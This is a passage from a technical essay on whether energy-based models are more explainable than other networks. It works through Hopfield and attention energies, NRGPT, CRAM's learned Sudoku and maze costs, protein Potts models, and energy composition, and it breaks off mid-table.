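The term sᵀx ties the state to the incoming signal, and U holds the interactions among the block's own units. Nest and Ernoult choose G so that its gradient is the inverse of an activation function σ, the nonlinear function that an ordinary layer applies to each unit. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

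σ⁻¹(s) − x + ∇U(s) = 0, and therefore s = σ(x − ∇U(s))

The state s appears on both sides of the equation, so in general a program has to iterate to find it. Without the interactions, U is zero and the equation becomes s = σ(x), which is an ordinary feed-forward layer. For the logistic function, G is s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s) for each unit, with gradient log(s / (1 − s)). Setting this gradient equal to x gives s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a standard sigmoid layer minimises an energy using a formula, without iterating.

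This derivation shows the difference between the two kinds of inference more clearly than the terms "search" and "forward pass" do. Energy minimisation does more than a feed-forward layer when the best value of one unknown depends on the values of the others. Otherwise, each unit can be solved separately, and the energy is just another way of writing the layer.

Block size seems to make little difference to accuracy. Nest and Ernoult divided a Hopfield-type network into blocks of various sizes, keeping the number of layers the same, and its performance held up on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A 16-layer version reached 46% accuracy on ImageNet32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. This was a record for equilibrium propagation, a training method that compares two settled states of the network, but not for image classifiers in general. In both experiments, each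 block minimises its own energy and cannot revise the blocks before it, so the network as a whole does not descend a single energy.

### Attention as one descent step

Transformers also contain an energy-minimisation step. In attention, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vector of every token available to that position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token receives.

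The modern Hopfield network stores patterns x₁, …, x_N and gives a state ξ the energy

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_iᵀξ) + ½ξᵀξ

where β sets how sharply the energy favours the best match. Differentiating the logarithm produces a softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of one:

∇E(ξ) = ξ − Σ_i p_i x_i, where p_i = exp(β x_iᵀξ) / Σ_j exp(β x_jᵀξ)

A descent step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from ξ. The ξ terms cancel, so the new state is Σ_i p_i x_i, a weighted average of the stored patterns.

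Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), β is 4, and the state is (0.8, 0.3). The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new state is (0.88, 0.12), which is closer to the first pattern. The energy falls from −0.467 to −0.497. If the stored patterns are the keys, the state is a query, and β is 1/√d for keys with d dimensions, the weights are exactly those of transformer attention.

Dai and Du conclude that an attention layer performs one step of energy minimisation, but the two operations differ. The descent step averages the keys, whereas attention averages the values, a different set of vectors produced by a separate learned matrix. A transformer then adds the result to the token's existing state. With these two changes, the new state is not guaranteed to have a lower Hopfield energy than the old one. Each layer also has its own matrices, and therefore its own keys and energy, so a stack of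 ordinary attention layers does not minimise a single energy.

The energy function does not make attention easier to explain either. The p_i are the usual attention weights, described as a Gibbs distribution over stored patterns. This description gives researchers who doubt that the weights explain a model's output no new reason to think they do.

### Making every layer a descent step

Turning a whole transformer into a descent on an energy requires changes to its design. The Energy Transformer (Hoover and colleagues, 2023) fills in the hidden parts of an image or a graph by gradient descent on the token states. According to *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025), such a model must run the same layer at every step, omit the separate output matrix that ordinary transformers use in attention, and have two feed-forward weight matrices that are transposes of each other.

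This design doesn't carry over to GPT-style language models, which predict the next token from earlier ones. They use a causal mask, which lets earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. Adding this mask to the Energy Transformer breaks the symmetry required for its updates to follow an energy gradient, and so removes its guarantee that the energy falls.

NRGPT gets round the problem by giving each token its own energy, which depends on that token and the ones before it:

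E_A = E_A(attention) + E_A(feed-forward)

Each layer moves every token down its own energy at the same time. Several constraints follow.

- All layers share their weights, because they are steps on one landscape.
- Attention and the feed-forward part act in parallel, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In a standard GPT one follows the other.
- The matrices that produce the output of attention are no longer free. The ones that compare queries with keys determine them, up to a step-size matrix η.
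- With the usual normalisation layers, the proof of descent requires η to be a positive constant times the normalisation layer's own scaling factors.

Even then the guarantee is weaker than for ordinary descent. The first token has nothing before it, so its energy falls until it settles. The second token's energy depends on the first, and can rise while the first is still moving. It is guaranteed to fall only once the first has settled, and each later token likewise depends on those before it. In 30-step tests on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic problems, the final energy was lower than the initial one in every run, but the energies of single tokens rose and fell along the way. Dehmamy and colleagues therefore warn that changes in energy would be an unreliable signal for when to stop. Holding the earlier tokens fixed would restore the guarantee, but tokens would then have to be processed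 one at a time.

The NRGPT paper compares its model with a standard GPT and with a recurrent GPT, which also repeats a single layer but has no energy. On ListOps, NRGPT did nearly as well as the recurrent GPT, which learned the task at about 23,000 parameters. Two versions of NRGPT learned it at 24,000 and 29,800. NRGPT's results on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, are less favourable, as measured by loss (lower is better).

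| Model | Parameters, same width | Validation loss | Parameters, similar size | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At the same width, nearly all the increase in loss comes from repeating one layer, not from the energy. At a similar number of parameters, which is the fairer comparison, repeating the layer adds 0.15 to the loss and the energy adds a further 0.22. Some of the energy's effect may come from poor tuning, since NRGPT was more sensitive to its training settings. NRGPT also uses up to twice as much computation per step as the recurrent GPT. It scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 29.3% against 28.0% for the standard GPT. But random guessing would score 25%, and Dehmamy and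 colleagues advise caution about this result.

They also found that the versions which provably descend the energy do not necessarily perform best, so a user may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose layers are really descent steps.

### Language models as energies over whole texts

A different equivalence concerns the probabilities a model assigns rather than its layers. An autoregressive model, such as a GPT, scores each possible next token, whereas an energy-based model scores the complete text. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for texts of limited length, each kind of model can be converted into the other without changing the probability of any text.

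Let s be the text so far and y the next token, and let r(s, y) be the token's contribution to the score of the whole text, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The conversion is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), where V(s) = log Σ_y exp q(s, y)

For the token that ends the text, q equals r. V summarises the value of all possible continuations, so the next-token score has to include what could come later.

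Suppose the two-letter texts "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" have energies 1, 4, 2 and 2. The exponentials of the negative energies add up to 0.386 for texts that begin with "a" and 0.271 for texts that begin with "b". An autoregressive model with the same distribution must therefore choose "a" as the first letter with probability 0.59, although energies are assigned only to whole texts. Computing that probability requires a sum over all possible endings, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes little computation, because r is q minus V and the model can compute both.

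Blondel and colleagues also prove that both kinds of model have the same lowest possible training loss, and that the conversion maps the solutions that reach it in one kind to those in the other. The theorem assumes that q and r can be any functions. For real networks, there is only a bound on the KL divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. It is at most 2T times the largest error in q, where T is the maximum length. In experiments on tiny artificial languages, where the exact partition function is computable, a transformer of each kind converged to the same loss. Blondel and colleagues say that the theory does not cover the difficulty of training, and that q is harder to learn because it must account for what comes later using only what came before.

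So the theorem doesn't show that a language model searches, or that its layers lower anything. It also yields less of an explanation than the title might suggest. Adding up r over a text makes the V terms cancel, all but the first, and leaves

Σ r = log p(text | prompt) + V(prompt)

A language model's implicit energy is its negative log-probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so anyone with access to the probabilities can already compute it, up to that constant.

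Dai and Du similarly point out that even when an energy is a short sum of terms on pairs of variables, summing out the later variables creates dependencies among the earlier ones, and the next-token scores become complicated functions of the whole text so far. In general, nobody can recover the original short energy from these scores. The conversion always returns some energy, but not necessarily one with terms a person could read.

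### Looped models

NRGPT and the recurrent GPT are both looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly to refine a hidden state. Most looped models have no explicit energy. The best-known small ones are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, and the Equilibrium Reasoners of 2026, whose training is meant to make right answers the states that the network settles into. All three are aimed at puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes.

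Looped models, like energy-based models, can run for longer on a hard problem, so this ability does not depend on an energy function. They also share some of the failures of energy-based models. *Energy-Guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) cites Ren and Liu, who found that looped models can settle at spurious fixed points, and Lai and colleagues, who traced slow reasoning to chaotic wandering near states that represent almost correct solutions.

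Zhao and Tang's program runs an Equilibrium Reasoner many times, scores the answers with an external energy written from the rules of the puzzle, and keeps the answer with the lowest energy. In the program's basic form, this energy does not influence how the network produces its answers. It can therefore faithfully explain why the program chose one answer over another, but not how the network produced any of them.

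### Studying the inside of these networks

A fixed number of descent steps is a network, so the tools researchers use on ordinary networks should work on it too. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden state. Another is a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden state as a mixture of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In circuit analysis, researchers alter individual components to find which ones a behaviour depends on. Some of this work might be easier when the descent steps share weights, because there is only one layer to analyse, although that layer may do different things to early and late states.

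An energy-based model also gives each token a number, its energy, at each step. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) runs NRGPT for six iterations and tests whether the energy at intermediate iterations predicts how long people take to read each word. If energy correlates with reading time, it measures something like difficulty. The correlation would not show what made a word difficult for the network, which is the question probes and dictionaries address.

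To test the claim about explanation directly, one would train an energy-based network and a looped network without an energy on the same data, then apply the same probes, dictionaries and interventions to both. Dehmamy and colleagues trained nearly such a pair, NRGPT and the recurrent GPT, but compared them on loss, text quality and test scores.

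## When the terms of an energy can be read as rules

Most of the energies described so far come out of a neural network as a single number. A pairwise energy gives people more to read, because it is a sum of costs on single variables and on pairs of variables:

E(y) = Σ_i B_i(y_i) + Σ_{i<j} K_ij(y_i, y_j)

B_i(a) is the energy added when variable i has the value a, and K_ij(a, b) is the energy added when i has the value a and j has the value b. If the variables are the squares of a Sudoku, a positive K_ij(7, 7) discourages a 7 in both squares i and j, and a zero has no effect on that combination. Anyone can take an answer, list the energy terms that apply to it and add them up.

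The argument for explainability is that someone who reads the energy terms knows the model's rules, and that those rules explain its answers. The first claim fails if different sets of terms can describe the same model, since two readers could then infer different rules. The second fails if the answer also depends on how the search runs. Sudoku is a good test of both claims because its rules are well known.

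### Rules written by hand

In 1985 Hopfield and Tank chose the weights of an energy by hand to look for short round trips through a list of cities. Hopfield (2006), in *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits*, did the same for Sudoku. His network has 729 units, one for each combination of a square and a digit, and its energy is

E = −(number of units that are on) + α × (number of conflicting pairs that are on)

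Two units conflict if they represent different digits in the same square, or the same digit in two squares of one row, column or box. There are 10,206 such pairs, and α sets the penalty for each. The solution has 81 units on and no conflicts, so its energy is −81. If α is large enough, no state has lower energy.

Every term of this energy is a rule of Sudoku, yet the network solved only the simplest puzzles in a collection from *The Times*. On harder ones, descent stopped at a local minimum that was not the solution. Hopfield then built a second network from the same rules. Its units can take any value from 0 to 1, and 324 extra units each enforce one requirement. One of them, for instance, requires that the values for a 7 in the third row add up to no more than 1. This network solved all 20 of the *Times* puzzles he gave it, including ten rated "fiendish", and about half of the hardest puzzles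 in a *Daily Telegraph* book. Because both networks have the same rules, nobody could have predicted this difference from the rules alone.

### Learning the costs from solved puzzles

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington instead train a model to learn the costs from examples. They call it the Compact Reasoning Associative Memory, or CRAM, and describe it in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, a preprint from November 2026. All three work at Prefrontal, a company in London.

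While CRAM is searching, a square can be divided between several digits. Write p_i for the list of probabilities of the nine digits at square i. The energy is

E(p) = (1/β) Σ_i p_iᵀ log p_i + ½ Σ_{i≠j} p_iᵀ K_ij p_j + Σ_i B_iᵀ p_i

where β controls how strongly the first term favours spread-out probabilities. Once every square has settled on one digit, the first term is zero and the rest is the sum of costs given at the start of this section. In the Sudoku version, each pair of squares has its own 9 by 9 table of costs and each square has nine single costs, which makes 263,169 numbers. All of them start at zero. Hoover and colleagues give the squares arbitrary numbers and do not tell the program which ones share a row, column or box.

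They train the costs by pseudolikelihood. For each square i that was blank in a solved puzzle, the program holds all the other squares at their right digits and computes the probability of each digit a:

q_i(a) = exp(−B_i(a) − Σ_j K_ij(a, y_j)) / Σ_b exp(−B_i(b) − Σ_j K_ij(b, y_j))

It then adjusts the penalties to make the right digit more probable. Suppose that digit is 5. A 3 in the same square would clash with the 3 in its row, the 3 in its column, and sometimes another 3 in its box. Raising the penalties for repeating a digit in those pairs of squares makes the 3 less probable.

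Squares that share no rule are a subtler problem. In a finished Sudoku, two such squares hold the same digit about 13% of the time on average, rather than the 11% expected by chance, because the digit has to go somewhere and the rules exclude it from other places. Counting matches alone would therefore suggest a weak attraction between them. Pseudolikelihood fits all the costs together, so the real rules can account for the extra matches. Hoover and colleagues also add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the costs, which sets a cost to exactly zero if the examples don't support it.

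Training takes 32 updates on 1,000 puzzles and runs in 42 milliseconds on one H200 graphics processor. That time excludes reading the files and a one-time start-up of less than a second.

To solve a new puzzle, the program fixes the clues, fills the other squares at random and runs Gibbs sampling, concentrating on squares whose costs are unusually high. It runs four searches at once and stops when any board's energy falls below a threshold fitted to the training solutions. The test set, Sudoku-Extreme, has 412,786 hard puzzles. Hoover and colleagues trained three models and ran each on every puzzle. Only 51 of the 1,238,358 attempts ran out of time, a success rate of 99.996%.

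### Reading the trained costs

In every training run, CRAM learned to penalise equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of squares that share a row, column or box. There are 810 because each of the 81 squares has 20 such partners, and 81 × 20 / 2 counts each pair once. This result clearly supports the first step of the argument.

Hoover and colleagues also ran an experiment that they present as a benchmark but that works as a test of faithfulness. They replaced the learned penalties with hand-written ones, giving equal digits on any of the 810 pairs the same penalty and everything else none. With the same kind of search, this energy solved every test puzzle with up to 19 times less computation. If the plain reading of the weights had left out something the model needed, the hand-written version should have done worse.

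The mazes are a more complicated case. Each has 30 by 30 cells and one route from start to goal, and the model has to mark every open cell as on or off the route. CRAM does this with only 18 parameters, which are the same everywhere in the maze. They consist of a 2 by 2 table for each of four directions to a neighbouring cell (the opposite directions follow by symmetry) and two single energy values. The search starts with every open cell marked as on the route. At each move, the program randomly picks one of the cells whose change would lower the energy, and changes it. Every such move marks the tip of a dead end as off the route, which makes the next cell the new tip, until only the route is left. This is a known maze-solving method called dead-end filling, and CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes with it.

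On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, the solution has higher energy than an empty board with only the start and goal on, so the costs can't be read as a description of what a correct route looks like.

A simplified energy shows how this can happen. It adds 1.5 for each cell that is on and subtracts 1 for each pair of neighbouring cells that are both on. The tip of a dead end has one neighbour that is on, so switching it off lowers the energy by 0.5. A cell in the middle of a corridor has two, so switching it off raises the energy by 0.5. A route of ten cells has an energy of 15 − 9 = 6, and no single change can lower it. The empty board has a lower energy, 3, but a search that starts with every cell on and changes one at a time never reaches it.

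So the 18 weights explain the answer only together with the starting point and the rule for making moves. Someone who knew just the weights and assumed the program returns the lowest-energy answer would predict an empty maze.

### How much the designers supplied

Hoover and colleagues write that they never give the energy the rules of a puzzle. They do build in some structure, and the amount varies by task.

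| Task | Values to fill in | Pair costs | Parameters | Start of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 81 squares, 9 digits | Separate table for every pair | 263,169 | Random digits |
| Maze-Unique | 900 cells, on or off | Neighbouring cells only, the same everywhere | 18 | All open cells on |
| N-Queens, 8 by 8 | 64 squares, queen or none | One cost per relative position | 113 | Given queens only |
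| Graph colouring, 8 points | 8 points, 3 colours | Separate table for every pair, which the edges of the graph adjust | 7,332 | Random colours |

The program gets little help with Sudoku. It relabels the digits at random during training, which in effect builds in the assumption that no digit is special, but it has to find the 810 pairs by itself. It had much less to discover in the mazes, because the designers had already decided that only neighbouring cells matter, that the same costs apply everywhere, and that the search begins with every cell on.

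### Comparison with looped models

Hoover and colleagues compared CRAM with seven looped models. The table shows five of them. Parameter counts and training times are for Sudoku.

| Model | Parameters | Training time | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Maze-Unique solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 1.2 hours | 54.62% | 39.97% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 2.5 hours | 85.73% | 92.23% |
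| Equilibrium Reasoner | 5 million | 2.0 hours | 99.49% | 93.00% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 1.8 million | 2.8 hours | 99.85% | 89.80% |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 32,800 | 9.0 hours | 99.87% | 99.23% |
| CRAM | 7,700 nonzero | 0.04 seconds | 99.996% | 100% |
| CRAM with hand-written costs | 1 distinct value (3 for mazes) | None | 100% | 100% |

CRAM also uses less computation than the looped models, each of which, at its best accuracy, uses at least 282 times as much per Sudoku. To solve 98% of a test set, CRAM needed only 30 different training puzzles, each in a hundred symmetrical variants, while the Energy-Based Reasoner needed 700. On the other two tasks, CRAM did about as well as the best rivals.

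The results call for some caution because the company ran the rival models as well as its own. Three of the looped models in the table had no recipe for these mazes, so Hoover and colleagues used recipes intended for another set. However, they released their code, and where a rival scored more than two points below its published result in their runs, they reported the published figure. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

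More importantly, they themselves conclude that a high score only shows that a model has learned "a few pairwise rules between answer cells", because one hand-written number solves the whole Sudoku set. Looped models are a way to learn tasks whose structure nobody has worked out. CRAM wins on tasks that a pairwise energy happens to fit exactly, which are also the tasks where readable weights are easiest to get.

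### Costs that predict the shape of a protein

Biologists use pairwise energies to study proteins, where nobody knows the rules beforehand. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but differ in many of their amino acids. Researchers line up the sequences position by position and fit a Potts model, a pairwise energy with one variable per position. Each variable has 21 possible values, for the 20 amino acids and a gap. The single costs capture which amino acids are common at a position, and the pair costs, or couplings, capture which combinations are unusually common or rare. *New Techniques for Ancient Proteins*, a 2017 study of proteins that help build iron–sulphur clusters, uses pseudolikelihood, the same fitting method as CRAM.

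Couplings can reveal a protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein constrain each other. If one mutates, the protein may work only if the other changes too, so the two positions vary together. But two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. Direct coupling analysis fits the whole energy to separate direct effects from indirect ones. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues, 2011) found that the method predicts many contacts correctly and, for most of the protein domains examined, reproduces the overall pattern of contacts. *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings* (Neuwald and Altschul, 2018) later confirmed across thirty superfamilies (large groups of related proteins) that coupling scores correlate with contacts at very high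 statistical significance.

These predictions, read off the weights of an energy, are real discoveries because they don't just pick out positions that are close along the chain. *From Principal Component to Direct Coupling Analysis of Coevolution in Proteins* (2013), for example, counts a pair as a correct prediction only if its positions are at least five apart in the sequence and come within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein. Randomly chosen pairs are typically more than 20 ångströms apart.

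However, this reading is much coarser than CRAM's. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions with 441 couplings each, or nearly 2.2 million numbers. Researchers compress each pair's table of couplings into one score, usually a corrected version of the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rather than reading the couplings as rules about particular amino acids. They then treat the highest-scoring pairs as likely contacts. *FilterDCA*, a paper on contacts between protein domains, describes this step as "surprisingly naïve". It works when the alignment contains many sequences, but the signal disappears with small alignments.

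A high score can also have causes other than contact within the folded shape. Morcos and colleagues found strong couplings that reflected a second shape of the same protein, a small molecule that links two positions, or contact between separate proteins in a complex. Espada, Parra and colleagues (2015) found in *Capturing coevolutionary signals in repeat proteins* that, in proteins built from repeated units, the repetition itself strongly biases the correlations between positions one unit apart. In all these cases the score accurately summarises the fitted energy, but researchers have to check against a measured structure whether the two amino acids touch.

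Deep networks are harder to read than Potts models. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) reports that some attention heads of a transformer trained only to model protein sequences pick out binding sites, where other molecules attach, and aspects of protein structure. Researchers had to find these heads by checking them one by one against known biology, whereas a Potts model has a table for every pair of positions by construction. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reviews methods for interpreting such networks after training, including attention scores and sparse autoencoders. It cites a study by Karimi and colleagues in which attention scores alone could not adequately explain predictions of how strongly a compound binds to a protein. Still, transformers have achieved state-of-the-art results in structure prediction, so biologists who want accurate structures have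 good reason to use them.

### Different costs, same energy

The energy of a Sudoku board can include a term for two squares in the same row that is 1 if their digits are equal and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 from this term whenever the first square holds a 7, and adding 1 to the first square's own term for a 7, leaves the energy of every board unchanged. The two changes cancel when the first square holds a 7, and neither applies when it doesn't.

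The terms now suggest completely different rules. The pair term is 0 for two 7s, so that pair looks harmless. It is −1 for a 7 in the first square beside any other digit, so that combination looks favoured. The single-square term seems to discourage any 7 in the first square. These apparent rules aren't facts about the model, because its predictions are the same as before.

A 9 by 9 table allows 17 independent shifts of this kind, so the data can determine at most 64 of its 81 entries. In CRAM, the L1 penalty settles the rest. The absolute values add up to 9 in the original table, which has nine entries of 1, and to 16 in the shifted table, so the penalty pushes training towards the original. The clean pattern of 810 pairs therefore comes from the penalty as well as from the puzzles.

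Protein researchers often penalise the sum of the squares instead. Applied to the pair costs in this Sudoku table, that penalty would favour 8/9 for equal digits and −1/9 for different ones, with 1/9 added to the single costs to compensate. The energy would be the same, but no entry in the table would be zero. The summary score used for proteins would fall from 3 to about 2.83, so scores are comparable only between models that follow the same convention.

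A reader who knows the convention can still compare the tables of weights and see which pairs interact, because no shift can turn a real interaction into a table of zeros. But a single entry has no definite meaning without the rest of its table.

### Rules that involve more than two things

Some rules cannot be broken down into rules about pairs. Suppose three switches are set correctly when an even number of them are on, meaning none or two. In any pairwise energy, the four correct settings have the same total energy as the four incorrect ones, because each combination of on and off for any two switches occurs once in each group. If the correct settings all have the lowest energy, the incorrect ones must have it too, so a pairwise energy cannot express the rule.

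The usual remedy is a hidden variable, which is part of neither the input nor the answer. Here it could have four values, one for each correct setting, and add 1 to the energy for every switch that disagrees with its value. The energy is pairwise again, but a person can read it only if they know what the four values stand for. If training had produced the values, they would be unlabelled, and any of the 24 ways of ordering them would give the switches the same energies. With thousands of hidden units, every term involves a unit whose meaning the reader must first work out, which is also a difficulty in interpreting an ordinary neural network.

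Hoover and colleagues found this limit on harder mazes that contain loops. Filling in dead ends doesn't open a loop, and choosing the shorter way round depends on distances that the pair costs can't represent. CRAM solved none of these mazes. They then added a hidden layer with one number for each open cell. The model repeatedly replaces each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers divided by a learned constant greater than 4, and adds a constant input at the goal. The numbers settle at values that shrink with distance from the goal, and the costs between neighbouring cells depend on these values. This version has 29 parameters and solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs.

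The network always failed on the same maze. Hoover and colleagues traced the error to a six-cell dead end beside the route, whose cells kept one another on through the pair costs. Few explanations of a network's mistakes are this specific. But people can read this hidden layer because its designers already knew that distance was the missing quantity and built the layer to compute it. They write that learning such quantities without knowing the task's design in advance remains an open problem.

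### An energy made of readable blocks

Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, take it that energies are usually opaque. In practice, they write, a large neural network almost always computes the energy, which makes it expressive but also a black box. Their alternative borrows a form from economics, where people choose what they like best within a budget. For an input x and a candidate answer y, a block computes

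U(x, y) = λ₀ tanh(p_u(x, y)) − λ₁ max(0, p_c(x, y)) − λ₂ |p_t(x, y)|

U is a negative energy, so higher is better. The functions p_u, p_c and p_t are polynomials with learned coefficients, and the λ values weight them. The first term is something to maximise. The second is a penalty that applies when p_c is above zero, as when spending exceeds a budget, and the third is a penalty that applies when p_t is not zero. A model can consist of one block or several layers of blocks.

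Their main example of a reading uses the Boston Housing data, which record house prices and other facts about neighbourhoods. They interpret a single trained block as the decision problem of a typical buyer. With P for the price and RM for the average number of rooms, its first polynomial is

p_u = −0.56 P² − 0.6 RM + 0.57 RM·P + remainder

Ma and colleagues keep only the two to five largest coefficients in each polynomial and leave every other term in a remainder. They then rewrite the expression as (1 − P)(1 + P − RM) plus the remainder, rounding coefficients of about 0.57 up to 1. Crime appears only in the third polynomial, which they call the buyer's beliefs. They suggest that buyers think crime affects other people's behaviour but not their own preferences.

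The formula is a shortened version of the model, so it could misrepresent the model in the way Rudin describes for surrogates. Deleting the remainder and measuring how far the predicted prices move would show how much the remainder matters. The story about crime also infers what buyers think from the coefficients, and the fit to house prices cannot justify that inference. Ma and colleagues point out that the preferences they find in deeper versions agree with published economics. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this agreement makes the reading plausible but does not make it faithful.

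They take non-uniqueness more seriously than most work on readable models. For a variant with smoother penalties, they prove that the model's utility function determines its parameters up to a class of equivalent ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that distinct blocks are linearly independent and that none is redundant. They acknowledge that it is less clear how well the result carries over to very large models. The theorem doesn't cover the housing model, which uses the original penalties.

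The restrictions seem to lower accuracy very little. Ma and colleagues compared their model with an energy computed by an ordinary neural network with a similar number of parameters. With one layer, their model's accuracy was 97.97% against the network's 98.15% on handwritten digits, 89.26% against 88.79% on pictures of clothing, and 89.52% against 88.74% on news articles. However, the versions that handle images are not the ones people can read. A block that takes in hundreds of pixels is hardly readable as a rule, and in the deeper models Ma and colleagues replace the polynomials with simple weighted sums, which they say makes the interpretation more qualitative.

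### The energy or the restricted form

Ma and colleagues call one of the two energy-based models in that comparison interpretable and the other a black box. The Energy-Based Reasoner and CRAM are a similar pair. Being energy-based did not make the larger model in either pair readable.

Readable weights can also be had without an energy. The formula for q_i, which CRAM uses in training, is a standard classifier that predicts one square from the other 80 in a single pass. Someone could train 81 of these classifiers separately, without defining an energy, and still look for pairs of squares with large weights. The protein study that uses pseudolikelihood does nearly this. Its "asymmetric" version fits each position separately, so every pair gets two estimates of its coupling. With an energy, the two would have to be equal.

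Even a transformer layer becomes readable under the same restriction. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023) studies a layer whose attention weights depend only on the tokens' positions. It proves that a single such layer learns the conditional probabilities of a Potts model, and that training it is exactly equivalent to fitting that model by pseudolikelihood. People can read the layer because it has one weight for each pair of positions, whether or not it is described in terms of an energy.

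The energy makes a difference when the model has to produce an answer. A classifier for one square needs the digits in the other squares, and most of those are missing in an unsolved puzzle. Adding the energy's terms gives one number for the whole board, which a search can lower, so the terms that people read are also the ones the search uses to find the solution. Looped models can solve the puzzle too, but nobody can read their weights as its rules.

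The costs explain the answer more or less fully, depending on the search. Before CRAM, other researchers learned pair costs for Sudoku from solved puzzles and passed them to an exact solver, a program that guarantees the lowest-energy answer. With such a solver, the starting point no longer matters, and if only one answer has the lowest energy, the costs alone determine it. This suits Sudoku, where the solution is the board with the lowest energy. On CRAM's mazes, an exact solver would miss the route, because the empty board has lower energy than the board with the route.

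## Adding energies together to combine requirements

CRAM's energy is a sum of values from small tables, but each term in a sum like this could be a whole neural network. One network might score photographs for smiles and another for wavy hair. Adding their energies, which is called composition, gives a new energy without retraining either network, and we can search for a picture that suits both by minimising the total. Nobody can read the inside of these networks, so the case for explainability has to rest on people knowing what each one is for.

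### AND, OR and NOT

Suppose energy A is 0 for everything in some set and a large number C for everything else, and energy B does the same for a second set. Dai and Du define three operations on such energies.

- A AND B is the sum, A + B. It is 0 where both requirements hold and at least C elsewhere.
- A OR B is −log(exp(−A) + exp(−B)), a soft minimum. It stays within log 2, about 0.69, of the smaller energy, so it is low wherever either requirement holds.
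- B AND NOT A is B − αA, where α sets how strongly A counts against a candidate. Negation needs a second energy because almost anything is "not a smiling face", including random noise.

Trained energies can take many values, not just two, so the operations act on probabilities. Adding two energies multiplies their densities, taking the soft minimum mixes them, and subtracting one energy from the other divides one density by a power of the other. Geoffrey Hinton's product of experts also multiplies densities, but trains the models together to describe one distribution. Composition uses the same formula to combine models that were trained separately.

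Adding a constant to A doesn't affect AND, because it cancels out of the product, but it changes A's weight in the mixture that OR produces. Choosing the weights of that mixture therefore requires the ratio of the two partition functions. NOT may not produce a probability distribution. If A and B are the energies of bell curves centred on 0, B − αA defines a distribution only when the variance of A's curve is more than α times that of B's. Otherwise the energy stays flat or falls away from the centre, and the probabilities can't add up to one.

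### Four candidates

Take four candidate answers and two energies, A = (0, 1, 3, 4) and B = (4, 1, 3, 0).

| Candidate | A | B | A + B | Probability | 4A + B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.00 |

Candidate 1 has the lowest A and candidate 4 the lowest B, but candidate 2 has the lowest sum. Its total of 2 splits into 1 from A and 1 from B, so it looks as though the two parts contributed equally. (OR would instead favour candidates 1 and 4, with a probability of 0.35 each.)

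That split depends on arbitrary constants. Adding 10 to every value of A changes no probability in the A + B column, but A then supplies 11 of candidate 2's 12 units. The differences between candidates stay the same whatever constants are added. Candidate 2 is still 1 higher than candidate 1 on A and 3 lower on B, which soundly explains why it is more probable.

Multiplying an energy by a constant does more harm, because it can change which candidate wins. If A is multiplied by 4, candidate 1 wins, although A still ranks the candidates in the same order. Going from candidate 1 to candidate 2 now raises A's contribution by 4 and lowers B's by 3. Both the result and its breakdown therefore depend on the relative scale of the parts. Separate training leaves that scale arbitrary, so, as Dai and Du point out, someone has to choose weights when combining the parts. The explanation "Candidate 1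 won because it suits A" is then incomplete, because it leaves out that someone multiplied A by 4.

If maximum likelihood training has fitted both energies well, a weight of 1 corresponds to the product of the two distributions. Engineers often choose other weights because the samples look better.

### The argument from known parts

The argument that composition explains an outcome is that the designers know which parts they added, and each part measures one requirement. Because the total energy is the sum of these parts, a person can look up what each part contributed to the program's answer and say which requirements decided it.

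Adding the energies is exact, but the conclusion also depends on four conditions. Each part has to respond to what its label describes, and the sum has to represent the combination the user meant. The search has to find the lowest total, because otherwise the answer depends on the search as well as the energies. The explanation also has to include the weights. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

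### Do the parts match their labels?

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) ran the first substantial test with images in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*. They trained one energy on the position of an object in computer-generated scenes and another on its colour, then sampled from combinations by Langevin dynamics. They checked the results with a classifier that was over 99% accurate on real test scenes.

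| Energies combined | Position matches | Colour matches |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 98.4% | 20.1% |
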